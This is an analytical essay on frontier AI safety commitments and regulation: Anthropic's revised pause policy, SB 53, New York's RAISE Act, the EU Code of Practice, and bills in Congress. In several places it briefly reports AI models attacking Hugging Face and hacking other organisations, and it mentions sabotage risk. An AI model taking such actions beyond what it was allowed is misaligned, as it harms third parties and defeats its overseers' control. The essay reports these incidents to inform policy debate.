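Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum where many AI safety researchers debate, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He thinks a policy the company can rewrite at any time isn't a commitment, and that Anthropic should have told people so from the start. He had no such complaint about Karnofsky, whose writing had mentioned escape clauses.

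Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had committed to pausing. But he maintains that unilateral pauses were never the aim, and he thinks one would not help. It could be a false alarm that makes later warnings less credible, and he expects that some companies close behind would treat it as an opportunity. He can imagine pausing alone someday being the best way to warn others, but he doesn't want a company to commit to it in advance. He also preferred rewriting the policy early to using its escape clause at the last minute, because he thought a last-minute exception would teach other companies that they could drop a commitment once it became inconvenient.

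The critics have a stronger case about what Anthropic let people believe than about what its policy said by the time of the change. Anthropic had called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. GovAI notes that many people took this as binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them. The 2023 version, which made an exception only for extreme emergencies, was close to an unconditional promise until the company chose to revise it. The second version was not, but readers had to find the footnote to know this.

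*The MisAnthropic Statement* took the criticism to a much wider public on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. Its main charge is that the company is racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about. It also accuses Anthropic of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges", though it doesn't mention pausing. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that organised the statement, did include the loss of the unilateral pause commitments among the charges in its announcement.

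Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* that more than 1,000 people had signed within a week. The signatories include safety researchers and people who want AI built as fast as possible, so the signatures are better evidence of wide distrust of Anthropic than of agreement about which safeguards it should have kept. "Quietly" is a poor description of the February change, which Anthropic announced and explained in public. Mowshowitz says Anthropic showed more integrity by breaking its commitments openly than it would have by breaking them silently later.

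His more serious objection to the new structure is that if the industry recommendations describe what safety requires, a company that does less is by definition not doing enough. Anthropic could correctly reply that no company can make the industry safe alone, but that doesn't excuse falling short on risks from its own models, such as sabotage.

GovAI's two reviewers at first disliked Anthropic's decision to drop its promise, but came to see it more favourably. They think the decision makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking a public promise would have damaged its reputation. But they had never expected Anthropic to honour the promise. They preferred dropping it to keeping it and relying on the escape clause, which would have given Anthropic a reason to argue that its added risk was small even when it wasn't.

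Their best criticism is that, by Anthropic's own reasoning, the company should push harder for rules that bind everyone if the problem is collective action. They also suggest that Anthropic make promises that don't depend on rivals, such as investing a minimum amount in its safety goals or requiring board approval for every release above a certain level of capability.

### Slowing down together

In June 2026 Anthropic called for an "option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", as described in the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. In September Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that companies must slow the growth of their models' abilities so that safety work can keep up. He gave two reasons: AI was speeding up its own development, and OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. His plan has three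 steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Some of this is legally difficult without government support.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals do. If other companies did the same, evaluators inside each company could confirm which safeguards it had. That would help test the weakest premise in the argument for relaxing safeguards, and it might give Anthropic the strong evidence about its competitors that its promise to match them requires.

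Amodei announced further steps on 30 November. Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to secure its model weights and improve alignment. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that it had also paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development altogether "infeasible and undesirable".

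Anthropic was therefore slowing down without its rivals, nine months after it dropped its commitment to pause even if they did not. Karnofsky had predicted in February that a policy like Anthropic's would not lead any frontier company to slow down significantly on its own. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", but the policy did not require the delay, so Karnofsky's prediction may still be right. For the same reason, Anthropic can end the delay whenever it is satisfied with its own progress.

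The company also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) notes that Amodei himself recommends 60 to 90 days. The mathematician Olle Häggström finds the promise hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the point of greatest danger. On that assumption, the waiting periods would add at most:

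14 days: 6 × 14 = 84 days

60 to 90 days: 6 × 60 = 360 days, to 6 × 90 = 540 days

Amodei wrote in September that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The wait he recommends would provide about 12 to 18 months, and the one his company, Anthropic, has adopted would provide less than three months. He proposed the longer wait as part of a law for all frontier developers, so the gap gives a rough idea of how much protection Anthropic is willing to give up while its rivals remain free to go faster.

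## How laws and codes set safeguard requirements

A law can bind every developer at once, so a careful company doesn't have to fall behind its competitors by obeying it. But its drafters have to decide how much to require. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but doesn't tell them which safeguards to use. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the bill prescribes no particular standards and simply requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks.

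### Four ways to write the duty

A law or code can require developers to publish a framework, as California's law does, or to achieve an outcome, such as safeguards strong enough to keep risk acceptable. It can also list specific safeguards or let a regulator decide case by case. Developers also list safeguards and set outcomes in their own frameworks, but they judge their own compliance, whereas a law can give that judgement to someone else.

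| What the law requires | What evaluators have to do | What happens as capabilities change |
|---|---|---|
| A published framework | Compare the company's conduct with its own text | The company can update quickly, and can also weaken its promises |
| An outcome | Measure whether safeguards achieve it, using an agreed test and pass mark | The goal stays relevant, but old tests stop working |
| Named safeguards | Check that each one is present and running | The list goes out of date until someone amends it |
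| A regulator's decision on each model | Judge all the evidence quickly, with deep access to the model | The regulator can adapt at once if it has the staff and the information |

Anthropic's filters show the weakness of laws that name specific safeguards. If a law had required the filter design from early 2025, companies would have had to keep paying for it after Anthropic found a far cheaper one.

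Laws that require outcomes avoid this problem but depend on tests that may not exist. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) made this objection to OpenAI's proposed federal framework, whose requirements, including severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits, rely on methods that nobody has yet developed. Passing such a law wouldn't create the tests, and without them a company and its regulator could argue indefinitely about whether the company had complied.

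*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends California's choice as a way to learn. Policymakers who act early may entrench rules that don't work, while those who wait may leave society exposed. If developers have to disclose their methods and the evidence behind them, governments can write better rules later. This is a good argument for starting with published frameworks but a weaker one for stopping there, and the report itself says SB 53 should not be the final step.

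### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act obliges providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which are roughly risks of large-scale harm. A company can show that it complies by signing a voluntary code. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets out what a signatory must do for each risk:

1. Define measurable risk tiers based on what models can do, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached.
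2. Describe the safeguards it would need at each tier.
3. Justify why these tiers keep the risk acceptable, with a safety margin for poor tests, later improvements in the model and safeguards that fail.
4. Go ahead with development, release or use only if the risk is acceptable.

The developer therefore chooses both the capability and the safeguard, but it has to link them in advance and explain the link to the EU's AI Office. The Code lists eight kinds of safety measure as examples, including input and output filters, refusal training and staged access, but what it requires is that safeguards be appropriate and sufficiently robust against attacks such as jailbreaks, given how the developer releases the model.

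The Code is more specific about security. A signatory must set a Security Goal that specifies which attackers it intends to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. An appendix lists security measures, and a company may replace one with another that achieves the same objective. The Code doesn't specify how sophisticated an insider a company must be able to stop, so it is unclear whether a company may exclude sophisticated insiders, as Anthropic does in its ASL-3 standard.

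The Code exempts a model from its security commitment if anyone can download a more capable one. This exemption applies the marginal-risk argument, and it makes sense for theft because a thief gains little from stealing a model that is worse than a free one. The Code doesn't extend the exemption to other safeguards.

Evaluators have more to do here than under SB 53. Signatories must use state-of-the-art tests, including open-ended ones. They must also give enough independent evaluators free access to each model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. This access isn't required if the model counts as similar to or safer than one already assessed. The AI Office then must judge whether a company's justification is adequate. The independent experts who led the drafting wanted the office's safety unit to grow to 100 people.

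CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, points out that providers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, but can't adjust their tolerance just before a release because they have to set the criteria first. This limits providers only partly, because a signatory may revise its framework if it records how and why and sends the new version to the AI Office within five business days. A company can therefore weaken a tier, but the regulator will see the change. A company may also express its risk estimates in words such as "moderate", so two companies with very different tolerances could both comply.

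### A sample framework for the Code

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a hypothetical developer might assign safeguards to each tier. METR notes that the Code does not prescribe these pairings and that the safeguards may not be sufficient.

| Risk | Capability that triggers the tier | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Solves half of the hacking challenges that take a median expert eight hours | SL3 security before development. Identity checks for advanced functions, monitoring, and best-effort refusals and filters before release |
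| Chemical and biological weapons | Significantly raises non-experts' chance of making or using a weapon that could kill more than 100 people | SL3 security before development. Identity checks, monitoring, and filters with no universal jailbreak after thousands of hours of testing before release |
| Automated AI research | Completes half of the machine-learning projects that take experts eight hours or more, or makes researchers more than twice as fast | SL3 or higher and public disclosure before development. Monitoring and an independently approved safety case before internal use |

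These pairings are much easier to check than a promise of "appropriate" safeguards, because an evaluator could run the eight-hour challenges and look for the identity checks. They also become outdated quickly. By June 2026, METR could not find an upper limit to Mythos 5's abilities on its hardest software tasks, so a leading developer using this sample would almost certainly have passed the automated-research tier. The Code would then require the developer to define a higher tier and the safeguards for it, whereas a statute with a fixed tier would have needed an amendment.

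METR instead presumes that a model has reached the biological tier if it scores about as well on biology tests as Claude Opus 4 and two other models whose developers had already taken precautions. The company can overturn the presumption with better evidence, such as a laboratory trial. The regulator therefore doesn't have to prove that the model is dangerous, and the company has a reason to pay for the trial.

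### California and New York

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Its full requirements apply to developers that use a very large amount of computing power and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework, comply with it, release a transparency report with each new model, and regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Developers that meet the computing threshold but not the revenue threshold must publish only a high-level report.

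The law does not specify which safeguards a capability requires. If a company writes in its framework that a model able to help novices make weapons must have classifiers, it has to run the classifiers. A company that makes a vaguer promise has less to comply with, so the law gives companies some reason to be vague. Publishing the frameworks counters this only if customers, journalists or investors punish weak ones.

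The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. For the smallest company subject to the full duties, that is at most 0.2% of annual revenue. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

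An annual review helps keep the law current. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that a state department must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of covered models and developers, after considering input from groups that include academics and industry. These updates keep the right companies within the law but don't raise the standard they have to meet. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* reports that California went further in November 2026 by recommending baseline standards set by the state, though these are only proposals.

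New York's RAISE Act also lets developers decide which safeguards a given capability requires. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* cites the act, SB 53 and an Illinois bill as signs of an emerging consensus that developers should publish and follow safety frameworks.

### Three proposals in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals on frontier AI, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

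| Proposal | Who would judge the safeguards | Could the government block a release? |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Representative Trahan) | Independent verification organisations, with no binding federal safety standards | Yes, if the model is dangerous |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Schiff) | Independent organisations test the model; the government approves it | Yes. No advanced model could come out without approval |
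| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft (Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies, applying government standards | Yes. The Commerce Secretary could block a model judged unacceptably dangerous |

The MONITOR Act would put the burden on the developer, since a model could not be released until the government approved it. The FRONTIER Act would allow a release unless the government acted. The difference matters most when the evidence is unclear, as it has been for biological weapons. A regulator that can't determine whether a model is dangerous could withhold approval under the MONITOR Act, but might struggle to justify blocking the release under the FRONTIER Act.

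The draft SAFE AI Act would reach furthest into development. Government evaluators would test models before companies used them internally, and the regulator could limit how fast capabilities grow or require a stated level of human oversight. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which would probably cover an incident like the one at Hugging Face.

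According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the draft legislation's emergency powers are for models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". A regulator would need to know what counts as evidence of such a danger, and developers would need to have practised shutting a model down.

Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to come into effect, although the emergency powers would begin almost at once. On Anthropic's illustration of normal progress, ninefold growth a year in computing power and methods combined, models would change a great deal in that time:

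normal pace: 9^1.5 = 27 times

doubled pace: 81^1.5 = 729 times

A standard written on the day the bill passed could be obsolete before it applied. This is a reason to let the regulator revise standards rather than write test scores into the statute.

### The GPT-5.6 preview

The US government has also influenced model releases without a statute. It asked OpenAI to start the release of GPT-5.6 with a limited preview. A preview gives testers more time to find weaknesses before most potential attackers can use the model.

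An executive order set up voluntary federal reviews of AI models days before Roll Call published *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* on 4 June 2026. By October, Conner (2026) was calling the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. Hashim and colleagues likewise describe the MONITOR Act as formalising what the administration already does. In December, the White House's SI Force gave developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors.

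A request can work faster than a law, and officials can tailor it to one model. But Conner notes that the government had not published its framework, so outsiders didn't know which models it covered. Without a published standard, evaluators have nothing to check safeguards against, and developers can't easily tell what would satisfy the government, or appeal if they disagree. A later administration could also drop the practice without a vote.

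### What drafters dropped, and for whom

California's legislature passed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. According to an Assembly committee analysis, one version would have required developers of models that cost at least $100 million in computing power to train to assess the models' risks, subject to outside audit, before using or releasing them. It would also have created a state division to oversee the process and required operators of large computing clusters to check their customers' identities.

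In July 2024, Anthropic asked California legislators to remove the proposed Frontier Model Division from SB 1047 and to limit the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. Legislators made versions of both changes in August and passed the bill, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. Latham & Watkins notes that its successor, SB 53, has smaller penalties and does not require developers to prevent downstream misuse of their models.

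A 2025 committee analysis of SB 53 weighed the concern that premature safeguards could stifle innovation against a warning in the *International AI Safety Report* that waiting could make protection impossible. SB 53 reflects the concern about innovation most directly in its lighter duties for smaller companies, which have less money to spend on compliance.

New York also moved from requiring an outcome to requiring a framework. The RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed that ban and brought the act closer to SB 53.

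Drafters revised the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice after each round of comments. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) refined its measures after feedback on the second draft, and the drafters planned workshops for providers before the final round. LexisNexis said a draft from that spring kept to safety objectives but gave companies flexibility in how to meet them. The final text keeps that flexibility in its clause on alternative security measures and lets small companies report in less detail. The drafters credit feedback only in general terms, so outsiders can't trace a particular change to the company that wanted it.

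Bills can also get stronger as they are revised. The June 2026 draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have overridden state laws on frontier AI for three years, and the bill introduced in July also aimed for uniform national rules. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) presents that uniformity as a benefit for developers. After a summer of incidents in which AI models hacked other organisations, Trahan's revised version would not override stronger state laws. But Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the original bill, has not formally joined the revised version, so the stronger text may have fewer votes.

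### How far to rely on developers

Drafters have good reasons to consult developers. Developers have much of the relevant technical expertise, as Singer and colleagues note, and are best placed to measure how a safeguard affects their own systems. A drafter who required SL5 security in 2024 would have been asking for something RAND considered impossible at the time. Consultation can also improve safeguards. The Code encourages companies to develop targeted methods, such as filters that block weapons work without harming medical research, and developers know best where such methods are feasible.

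Governments can also get some of this knowledge by hiring people from AI companies. The chairs who led the Code's drafting point out that Britain's AI Security Institute recruited technical experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by hiring quickly and paying more than government usually does. Experts also move from policy work to AI companies. One of the Carnegie report's writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Such moves make it harder to find experts with no stake in the outcome, though they don't discredit the advice these experts gave.

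The strongest recent evidence against relying on developers is a bill that Anthropic drafted and circulated privately to lawmakers. Politico published a leaked copy on 16 October 2026. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, describes several provisions that would have made safeguards hard to enforce:

- Outside evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or define what counts as a safe model.
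- To stop a dangerous model, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no deference to its judgement or the evaluators'.
- The court would have to consider the harm that a block would do to the developer, users and the public. The draft did not tell it to consider the harm of leaving the model available.
- States could not suspend a model because of catastrophic risk.

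Anthropic was already in a legal dispute with the government, so it had reason to fear arbitrary decisions, and independent courts are a sensible protection against them. But the draft protected the company much more than the public, because a department that needed a court order could lose weeks while a dangerous model was in use. Hashim also praises the draft's provisions on company security, containment failures and automated research, so Anthropic's technical knowledge did improve parts of it.

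Critics could object only because someone leaked the text. Within three days, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said that the language overriding state laws was not precise enough and that the company would revise it. Unequal access to drafters matters even when a company offers useful advice, because biologists, security researchers and safety groups can't correct a proposal they haven't seen.

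In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups urged the Senate to let the government, not companies, set binding standards. Drafters can still consult developers. They can ask a company for measurements of cost and delay, publish its proposals with trade secrets removed, and give its critics the same draft at the same time. If a company says a safeguard is impossible, the law can allow a delay or an equivalent method, as the EU Code does for security, without letting the company decide how much protection the public needs.
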